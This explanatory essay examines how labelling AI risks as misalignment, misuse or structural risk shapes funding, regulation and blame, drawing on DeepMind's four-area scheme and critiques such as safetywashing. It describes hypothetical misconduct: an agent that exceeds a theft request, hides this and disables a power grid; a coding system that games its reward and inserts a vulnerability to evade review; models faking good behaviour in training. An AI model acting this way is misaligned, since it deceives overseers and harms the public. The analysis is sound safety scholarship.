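# How calling an AI threat misalignment, misuse or structural risk affects funding, regulation and responsibility

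## What misalignment, misuse and structural risk mean

Researchers, AI companies and governments use the terms misalignment, misuse and structural risk to classify the ways artificial intelligence could cause a disaster. Misalignment means that an AI system causes harm by acting against its developer's intent. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and the interactions of many people, companies or states, and that changing one person or system would not have prevented.

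A single disaster could easily involve misalignment, misuse and structural risk. People still tend to describe it as only one of these, and their choice may have practical consequences because each label is associated with different experts, remedies and ideas about who should act. Whether the choice actually changes what funders, legislators and the public do is an empirical question, and answering it requires using the terms carefully.

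### From two categories to four

An early label was "accident", which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used for unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. In the paper's running example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, so it might disable its own vision to avoid finding any. The designers mean no harm and have a sensible goal, but they specify it badly. Amodei and his co-authors chose everyday examples because they thought that talk of superintelligent machines led to needless speculation, and they wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the paper set the field's early technical agenda.

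The other half of the pair, misuse, came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. It covers only cases in which someone deploys AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. The topics it lists as out of scope include threats that arise between non-malicious actors, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups. It calls these threats real and urgent but leaves them for others to study.

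One of the 26, Allan Dafoe, took up the omission a year later. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts now divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, which left out harms that occur when the technology works as designed and no one abuses it. Their example was the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural perspective", partly because they thought the misuse and accident categories covered only the last link in a causal chain.

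Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the three perspectives by what an analyst imagines changing. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or less access, while an analyst of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. An analyst who takes the structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any single agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

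Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the version that many people now use. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Dafoe is again among them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They name four areas, and the old accident category comes apart into two of them:

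- Misuse: a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid, for instance, may not know that a line needs maintenance, and may overload it and cause a power cut.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from the dynamics among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

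Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly, so misalignment in their sense includes much more than a machine with schemes of its own. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A program that rejects loan applicants from a minority because of a bias in its own workings is therefore misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone who is, unknown to it, at a funeral has instead made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

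The four areas group together risks that respond to similar remedies, so the labels already assume which remedies suit which risks. DeepMind chose to work on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues insist that their scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps. Their example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Other people who borrow the list tend to leave out this caveat.

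The meaning of "structural" also changed between 2019 and 2025. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the word to describe a way of looking at any risk, including accidents. Their main example was an accident, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

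Under the 2025 definition, that crash is not a structural harm if the test applies to the crash alone, because the car could have stopped if the engineers had left the brake on. If the test applies to the risk of such crashes at companies under such pressure, that risk is probably structural, because other engineers in the same position might well have made the same choice. The 2019 article is about levels of risk, while the 2025 wording is about whether a single change would have prevented a harm. People who argue over whether an event was "really" structural often seem to be judging different things, either the event itself or the risk of events like it.

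Other sources use these terms no more consistently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define misalignment as a conflict with human values, whatever the developer intended. Their three main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and they treat the race between companies separately, as an "amplifier" that makes every risk worse. Yet one of the rival schemes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the AI race its own category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote to inform governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control, the usual policy term for severe misalignment, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Systemic risks are effects of widespread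 use, such as lost jobs. In the European Union's AI Act, however, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The newest scheme, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), uses "structural risks" for slow effects on areas such as employment and education. In a policy document, "structural" or "systemic" risk therefore does not necessarily refer to competition between developers.

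### An invented blackout

The following scenario is invented, and it is a mixed-cause scenario: misalignment, misuse and structural pressure all contribute to it.

An AI developer cuts the safety testing of its new model from weeks to days to catch up with its rivals. A customer uses the model to run an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and tells it to steal a competitor's data. The agent goes far beyond the request and conceals what it is doing. In the process, it disables a power grid, whose operator had adopted AI under pressure to cut costs.

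Competition between AI developers is a familiar safety concern. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published risk lists, includes the concern that companies will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant thought that easing competition between developers could help avoid catastrophes such as "a rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure".

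| Label | What it fits in the scenario | Remedy it suggests | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent exceeded the request, hid this and disabled the grid | Better training and oversight of the model; monitoring and limits on what the agent can reach | The developer's safety researchers |
| Misuse | The customer ordered a theft | Refusal of harmful requests, vetting of users, prosecution | The developer's security staff; police and courts |
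| Mistake | Fits only if the agent did not know it would cause harm, which the concealment makes doubtful | Safety checks on actions before they take effect; gradual roll-out | The developer and the grid operator |
| Structural risk | Competition shortened the tests; cost pressure brought AI into the grid | Common minimums for testing, rules on liability | Legislators, regulators, industry bodies |

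Every row fairly describes part of what happened, but choosing a single answer is difficult because several published definitions rule out parts of the story. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) defines an accident as a case where the system does not work as intended, misuse as one where the operator means harm, and structural harm as one where the system works as intended and the operator means no harm. The blackout involved both a malfunctioning system and an operator who meant harm, so it counts as an accident and as misuse. It cannot count as structural, however much competitive pressure the developer was under. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, counts an agent's behaviour as "unintended" only if it emerges from a fully benign instruction. The customer's order to steal therefore disqualifies the case, even though nobody asked for a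 blackout.

Classifying an incident by intent is also difficult when the developer and the user want different things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They stress that alignment in this sense does not make a system safe, since a system that reliably obeys will also obey people with bad aims. In the blackout example, the developer presumably wants the agent to refuse to steal the data, while the user wants the data. When the agent starts stealing, it does what the user wants and defies the developer. Read literally, Shah and colleagues' definitions make the theft both misuse and misalignment, even before the agent reaches the grid. The blackout itself is simpler to classify, since neither the developer nor the user wanted it.

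The structural label is ambiguous here, as it was in the Uber case. This blackout would not happen with a more honest customer. But if every developer is cutting its tests to keep up, another customer and another agent may well cause a similar one.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

The table's last column lists who would carry out a remedy, not who was at fault. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "responsible" can mean at least three things: having caused the harm, being liable to blame or payment for it, and having the task of preventing it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer division, which goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and separates legal from moral liability. The three senses are usually enough for arguments about labels.

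The broadest sense of responsibility is causing the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. Under this test, which does not rank causes, the agent, the customer and the developer who cut the tests all caused the blackout. The grid operator did too, if its new AI gave the agent a way in.

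Liability covers fewer parties. It excludes the AI agent, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and because, in the view of Porter and colleagues, a machine that cannot choose to act otherwise is not a moral agent. The liability of each person or company involved depends on what they knew, what they could control and what the law required. Liability usually presupposes causation, but *What's my role?* (2024) mentions vicarious responsibility, in which someone answers for a harm they did not contribute to, as an employer may for an employee.

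Someone who did nothing wrong can still be responsible for preventing harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian deaths and injuries in war, frames this responsibility as a question of whose duty it was, or is, to do something about the harm. A regulator that played no part in the blackout may still have the job of preventing the next one. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility, and they call blame or payment for a past harm backward-looking responsibility.

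Much of the dispute over labels comes from confusing these senses of "responsible". An engineer says misalignment was responsible for the blackout, meaning that the agent's behaviour caused it, but a critic takes this to mean that nobody is to blame, since one cannot sue or shame an agent. Another person says the race was responsible, meaning that competition explains the shortened tests, and a lawyer takes this as an excuse for the company that shortened them. Someone else says the developer is responsible, meaning that it is best placed to fix the model, and the developer takes this as an accusation.

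Careful writing also shifts between causal responsibility and liability. Grey and Segerie say that they sort risks by "causal responsibility" to find points for intervention, which already links the cause of a harm to its prevention. In their misalignment category, the AI system bears the primary responsibility, which can only mean causal responsibility. A few lines later, they say that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across so many actors that the usual ways of holding people to account fail. Here, responsibility means liability.

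People who disagree about which label to use mostly agree that the choice matters, and they rely on three claims about its effects. The first is that labels affect funding, so that funders who think of AI disasters as misalignment pay for alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and pay less for work on institutions or on criminals. This claim would be false if funders supported the same projects under any label. The second is that labels affect law, so that a legislature worried about misuse imposes duties on users, while one worried about loss of control imposes them on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The third is that labels affect blame, so that people who read that a rogue agent caused a blackout would hold the developer less responsible than people who read that shortened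 tests caused it.

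## The case for treating misalignment as a separate problem

The main argument for keeping misalignment separate is that it may need different remedies from misuse. A category of risk is useful to the people who have to prevent harm if the same measures work against most of what is in it, and measures that stop a hostile person may do nothing against a hostile AI system. Shah and colleagues built DeepMind's four areas on this principle, sorting risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in mistakes or structural risks. The same kind of harm can therefore fall into more than one area. A cyberattack is misuse if a customer ordered it and misalignment if the system launched it against the wishes of everyone involved, and the developer would need different defences in the two cases.

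A developer can defend against hostile users partly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Training is much less reassuring when the model itself is hostile, since it may behave well in training only to avoid correction. Shah and colleagues give the example of a coding system that its developers reward whenever one of its changes goes into use. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. Vetting customers or filtering harmful requests wouldn't help here, because no customer asked for anything harmful.

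It is unclear how likely this is. Shah and colleagues think that flawed rewards are common and that future systems will very probably be able to plan. They are much less sure that training would produce harmful long-term goals. They rate that as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and as of 2025 they had not seen it happen.

Misuse and misalignment also require different evidence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what a malicious user can achieve depends on the user's ability, the AI's ability and the outside resources they can reach. To show that AI makes misuse worse, a researcher therefore has to compare what people can do with its help against a clear baseline. That comparison is of little use for assessing misalignment, where the question is whether the system departs from the goals or limits people set for it.

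### DeepMind's defences

DeepMind's approach to misuse starts by testing whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, limits access to vetted users and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Testers then try to defeat these protections by posing as malicious customers. Shah and colleagues would also like to delete the dangerous capability, but admit that nobody has found a reliable way to do so.

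There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. This is difficult when the model's work is too advanced for people to judge, so DeepMind wants AI to help. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a human decides who is right. The developer then uses these judgements in training and looks for unusual situations in which the model might still go wrong. In the second, the developer assumes the first has failed and treats the model like an employee who may be a spy, restricting its access, logging its activity and monitoring it constantly. However, training a model to satisfy its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour.

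Monitoring and access limits appear on both lists, so the two categories share some remedies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most capable models, notes that protecting the weights generally helps against both risks. But measures with the same name can work differently. Monitoring for misuse means looking for dangerous customers, while monitoring for misalignment means checking what the model does, sometimes with other AI systems that might also be misaligned and fail to report what they find. The tests also differ. A developer can check whether its safeguards would contain a misaligned model by having testers retrain the model to attempt something harmful.

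Google's rules on when safeguards are compulsory show the clearest practical difference. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability for misuse, Google requires safeguards on its use only when releasing it outside the company. For misalignment, and for models that could speed up AI research itself, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside the company. This makes sense because outside criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, whereas a misaligned model could do damage without being released. A company that classified every danger as misuse could follow rules like these and still run a misaligned model internally without the safeguards it needed.

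A developer's strategy may also depend on whether it mainly fears misuse or misalignment. *The cruel trade off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a LessWrong post, describes a laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse. Such a laboratory has a reason to build powerful defensive AI as fast as possible while releasing very little. Someone who fears accidents and thinks alignment is hard would see racing ahead as among the worst things the laboratory could do. If the post is right, treating the two risks as one would hide a disagreement about how fast to build AI.

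Even with a separate misalignment category, the people working within it may want different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that some dangers come from systems that are bad at a task and others from systems that are too good at it. A proposal to make AI more competent may therefore alarm researchers who worry about an AI takeover. DeepMind avoids part of this problem by treating mistakes separately. Its main remedy for mistakes is to make systems more capable, which would be a poor remedy for a system that already knows it is acting against its developer's wishes.

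### A task for the developer, and a name for the problem

Another argument for the category is that it identifies who has to act. Shah and colleagues say misalignment arises either when the developer rewards the wrong behaviour or when the system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations. In both cases the fault lies in the model, so a developer can look for it there, at least for particular inputs. Identifying misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the wider setting.

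In the hypothetical blackout, the police could arrest the customer and the grid operator could disconnect the agent, but neither could retrain the model. Only the developer could, unless it had published the weights, in which case others could too. This gives the developer a forward-looking responsibility to correct the model, but leaves open who should pay for the damage.

Another argument is institutional and harder to test. Police forces and security departments already deal with criminals, but work on models that deceive their own developers has no comparable established institutions. If an organisation puts this work under "security" or "product quality", the work may lose staff and money to problems that managers understand better. That loss could matter, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether current misalignment research will be enough as systems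 become more capable.

Google has since changed how its own policy classifies misalignment, which is a small test of this argument. In the September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google listed misalignment as its own type of risk and promised a set of critical capability levels for each type. The April 2026 version merges misalignment with the risks of AI that can do AI research, as the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes. The critical levels under the joint heading now concern research ability. A threshold for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances, is in a new, lower tier. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, for models that reach a critical level but not for those in the lower tier.

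Google says it added the lower tier to catch significant risks earlier, and models in that tier still need safeguards. The update is an improvement overall, according to the commentary, though someone worried about how risks are named could see the change as the start of a decline. Neither version of the policy shows whether misalignment teams gained or lost staff, so the institutional argument remains a plausible guess.

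### How alignment could make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that misalignment is a catastrophic risk in its own right. The argument, which they call credible but not yet established, is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system much more capable than people, with different goals from theirs, would have a reason to take control. But they also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, which is a problem for dealing with the two risks separately.

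They argue that a would-be dictator needs an AI system that reliably follows instructions at every step of a long plan to seize a country. A badly misaligned system wouldn't do this, so it would be of little use to the dictator, however dangerous it was in other ways. Alignment techniques provide this reliability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind these people prefer. Companies use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

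Training a model to be harmless should stop malicious users, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that it helps. But users regularly get round this training with carefully worded prompts, and anyone who can retrain the model can cheaply remove its harmlessness while leaving it helpful. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from people. This creates a similar problem, because if people can correct a system's goals, the wrong people may be able to replace those goals.

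Developers can misuse a model even more easily, since they don't need to trick it. They can train it to serve their own aims, or a government can force them to train it to serve the government's. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, give evidence that something like this already happens on a smaller scale. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse to answer. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can train a model to refuse them in the same way as requests for bomb-making instructions. Censorship by chatbots is far less severe than the catastrophes Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind, but it shows that alignment methods work for whoever controls them. Ball and Hackemann still consider alignment research necessary.

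DeepMind's scheme also has no category for misuse by a developer. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. If a developer deliberately trains a model to help a dictator, the developer intends the harm, so it is neither. It isn't a mistake or a structural risk either, because both require that nobody intends the harm. Shah and colleagues say their list is incomplete, but this is a large omission from a scheme that sorts risks by who has bad intent.

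Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the tradeoff is unavoidable by definition, because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want, including terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system serves. If it gave weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans. But partial alignment could instead make misuse easier while doing little to prevent a takeover.

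They conclude that the tradeoff is an empirical matter, and that several influential techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They admit that this judgement is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They also don't estimate the size of the increase, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of alignment it would cancel. They say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if every one of them makes misuse more likely.

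Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest ways around the problem. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. It doesn't make the system easier to steer, so it does little to help someone with bad aims. But a perfectly robust system would also be hard to correct if its goals were wrong from the start. AI control, the approach behind DeepMind's second line of defence, limits the damage a system can do whatever its goals are, and can account for who is using the system and how. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put particular weight on governance. Less intense competition, independent risk assessments before release, clear liability and checks on customers could reduce one risk without increasing the other.

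Misuse and misalignment still need separate categories because a hostile user and a hostile model call for different defences. But studying them separately can obscure how work on one affects the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think researchers overlooked the tradeoff partly because they analysed misuse and misalignment in isolation, without their social context. They propose, among other things, that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of how people could misuse the technique. Researchers could then keep specialising, but they would have to consider how their work affects misuse.

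### The part DeepMind leaves to others

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan mainly because each tends to need its own approach, and because many need new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to create. Their examples include people who prefer AI companions to human relationships and societies that gradually hand political decisions to machines. Even deciding what would count as a solution may require a political debate. These are good reasons, but they also show that structural risk does not meet the standard DeepMind uses for its other categories, which is that the risks in a category share a remedy. Structural risks are mostly those left over once the risks with common defences have been taken out.

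DeepMind's plan for mixed cases is to combine the defences for each kind of risk involved, though Shah and colleagues say future work should look for defences designed for particular combinations. In the blackout, a developer following this advice would use the defences against both misuse and misalignment, and any of them might have prevented the disaster. But the developer had cut its safety testing short, and longer tests were its best chance of discovering that those defences didn't work. DeepMind's plan has no defence against the competition that led the developer to cut testing, even though that competition could weaken all the other defences.

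Shah and colleagues recognise this dependence. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and warn that if only one developer protects its models, criminals can switch to another company's. Google likewise says that some of its safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Its policy on releasing models also allows it to consider, when judging the risk of misuse, whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, because one more model would then probably add little danger. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, weak safeguards at one could justify weak safeguards at another.

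A division of labour is sound only if someone takes on the part left out. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks to "future work" without saying who should do it. They don't list competition between developers as an example of structural risk, but discuss it under governance, which they also place outside the scope of their plan. A company can reasonably decline this work, but DeepMind's defences against misuse and misalignment rely on somebody doing it.

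## The charge that alignment language protects AI developers

Critics say that alignment language helps AI companies avoid blame or regulation, but their specific complaints differ. Some object to the word "accident", and some to talk of rogue machines. Others complain that companies count ordinary product work as safety research, or that developers gain too much authority over the rules that bind them. Evidence for one complaint may be irrelevant to the others.

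Several critics use the phrase "evading accountability", which could refer to a motive or an effect. A company might talk about rogue AI in order to distract regulators, or it might sincerely fear rogue AI and distract them anyway. The difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. To prove the motive, a critic would need evidence of what people at the company were thinking, such as internal emails. Proving the effect would instead require showing that people blame, regulate or buy differently when they hear a different label.

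### Whether "accident" excuses negligence

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger objected to the older pair of labels. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expected companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly unless regulation stopped them, as he thinks happens with any technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident would absolve people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

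Several commenters disagreed with him about what "accident" means. Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's paper on the four areas of risk, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wrote that people get blamed for accidents all the time. If a driver shuts his eyes on a dare and hits a shop, that's an accident and plainly his fault. Byrnes also mentioned the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. President Carter's commission on it had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame in its report.

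Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, noting that people who work in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. He and Byrnes agreed that an accident is something nobody intended, and that people usually blame unintended harm less than intended harm. Coutu concluded that the word is wrong for sloppy safety work, which deserves full blame. Byrnes replied that the word rules out only intent and leaves open whether someone was careless.

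This version of the charge claims that the word "accident" affects whom people blame, which would be easy to test. A researcher could give two groups the same story, change one word and ask who was to blame. The commenters instead argued from examples and from how the word sounded to them. Boeing and Three Mile Island show that "accident" doesn't prevent blame, but they can't show whether people would have blamed the companies more if the events had been called something else. Investigators had also found out what went wrong in both cases. "Accident risk" describes a disaster that hasn't happened, and the word may have more influence when there is nothing to investigate yet.

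Shah also thought that Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was worse because it suggested that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He still thought that structural risk often described reality better, but he could see a rhetorical argument against putting it that way. He worried that Shah's alternative would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

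Other terms have problems too. One commenter suggested "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger replied that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was about someone else. Bensinger also objected that "accident" sounds minor, since the word covers things like breaking a plate.

DeepMind's newer terms, "misalignment" and "mistakes", don't settle the dispute. Calling the blackout misalignment implies that the developer didn't want the grid to fail, but leaves open whether the developer was negligent in cutting its safety tests. Critics could also object to the word "knowingly" in DeepMind's definition, for a different reason.

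### Whether talk of rogue systems moves blame to the machine

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres made this charge in a 2024 paper about the people and companies trying to build AGI. In the abstract, on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they accuse this movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, questions whether the acronym is informative. Companies could benefit from talk of safety whatever the history of their ideas, so the argument about accountability doesn't depend on whether the acronym is informative.

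In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) distinguishes two ways companies might evade accountability. One is to describe AI systems as if they were human, which allows companies to avoid answering for their own exploitative and deceptive practices. The other is to emphasise existential risk, which allows them to avoid answering for harm they have already caused and to call themselves safety organisations while making unsafe products.

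DAIR (2023) argued in a public statement that people credit machines with agency that belongs to their makers when language exaggerates what automated systems can do or makes them sound human. It concluded that the companies that build these systems should be accountable for their outputs.

These arguments are mainly about AGI, existential risk and machines that sound human, so they apply only partly to the misalignment category. A developer can report that a model broke its instructions without suggesting that it is sentient. Engineers also need to say that the agent disabled the grid, because they must describe behaviour to correct it. Still, DeepMind's wording makes it easy to imagine blaming the system instead of the company, because it describes a system that "knowingly" does harm and that its developer monitors like an employee who may be a spy.

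Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take up Gebru and Torres's argument in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They argue that alignment's technical focus, together with the idea that misaligned AI threatens human survival, helps those who develop and deploy AI evade accountability. Drawing on earlier critics, they add that accidents are by-products of choices about design, data, computing power and release. On this view, a developer who describes a failure as surprising behaviour that "emerged" from the model leaves out its own decisions. Three of the six authors work at Google, one of them at Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside a company it applies to.

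Smart and colleagues' own evidence, however, is about how alignment papers treat human values. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82 per cent used people's preferences as a substitute. The first figure is uncertain, since the annotators agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. The second partly reflects how they chose the papers, which was by collecting those that cited four influential works, mostly about training models on human preferences. The results suggest that many alignment researchers are vague about whose values they serve. They don't show that anyone escaped blame as a result, and for that claim Smart and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres.

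Some of the criticism is also about motive. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on". She was talking partly about the poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, on whom the AI industry depends. Their working conditions don't show whether there was a concerted effort to hide anything. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes how companies such as OpenAI adopted the term AGI, which became central to their marketing. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to use the term, but that doesn't show they are insincere, because people often believe things that help them sell a product.

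The effect is easier to study, since psychologists can describe the same harm with and without a machine that seems to act on its own. It can also occur when everyone is sincere and long-term risks are real. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object that extreme positions, such as those about superintelligence, undermine effective governance.

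A related objection concerns money and attention more than blame. Critics say that focusing on unlikely but extreme future risks diverts talent and funding from harm that is already happening. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and they think such disagreements help explain why AI safety and AI ethics researchers so rarely work together. In their network of authors from major AI conferences, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. A company could divert money in this way and still take full blame for its failures, so evidence for the distraction argument isn't evidence that alignment language protects developers from liability.

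### Whether product improvements pass as safety research

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety work when it mainly makes AI more capable or marketable. The best-known evidence comes from people who worry about AI disasters themselves, most of them at the Center for AI Safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether tests meant to measure a model's safety instead measure how capable it is.

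They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 common tests of capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They adjusted the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. If B is the table of adjusted scores and PC₁ is that combination, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models, so it is a reasonable summary of how capable each model was.

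Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They repeated the comparison using the amount of computation used to train each model in place of capability. A high correlation means a company could improve its safety score simply by training a bigger model.

For alignment, they looked at two popular tests. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, an AI judge grades a chatbot's answers to 80 questions, and its grades are meant to match human preferences.

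| Alignment test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40 per cent as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so these alignment tests were about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models that had it.

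This is a serious problem for anyone who offers such scores as evidence of safety, but it has much less bearing on misalignment in DeepMind's sense. Both tests measure whether people, or a judge imitating them, like a chatbot's answers, not whether a coding agent would sabotage its reviewers. Ren and colleagues make the similar point that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, these tests aren't capturing them. The study also dates from 2024, when models such as Llama 3 were current, and the correlations may have changed since.

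The study measures the opportunity for safetywashing but doesn't count how often companies take it. Calling an improvement in capability a safety measure isn't always dishonest, either. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm if misused. A separate misalignment category may make safetywashing harder, because a developer can't show that it has reduced misalignment simply by pointing to a model that makes fewer errors.

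This version of the charge is the easiest to test, because anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation for a new model or benchmark. Ren and colleagues recommend that future safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Later criticism has been less exact. Smart and colleagues quote Jessica Dai's argument that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". This is plausible, but to confirm it someone would have to check how much of what companies publish as alignment research does anything besides improve the product.

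Smart and colleagues also give an example of what a company might gain from alignment language. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. According to them, it chose these models because Anthropic claimed that its training method, which is based on a written list of principles, makes them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. If so, the Parliament accepted the word "aligned" in place of evidence that it should have asked for. Their source is earlier work by Kris Shrishak, one of the colleagues, and the Parliament's procurement records would be a better test. Calling a product aligned is also quite different from warning about rogue machines, since it reassures buyers and a warning about misalignment ought to worry them.

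### Whether the framing lets developers write their own rules

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks that confusing alignment with safety lowers the standard developers have to meet. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, compares alignment to what engineers call a system requirement, which states what a system must do to satisfy the people it is for. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could do, including when it meets all its requirements.

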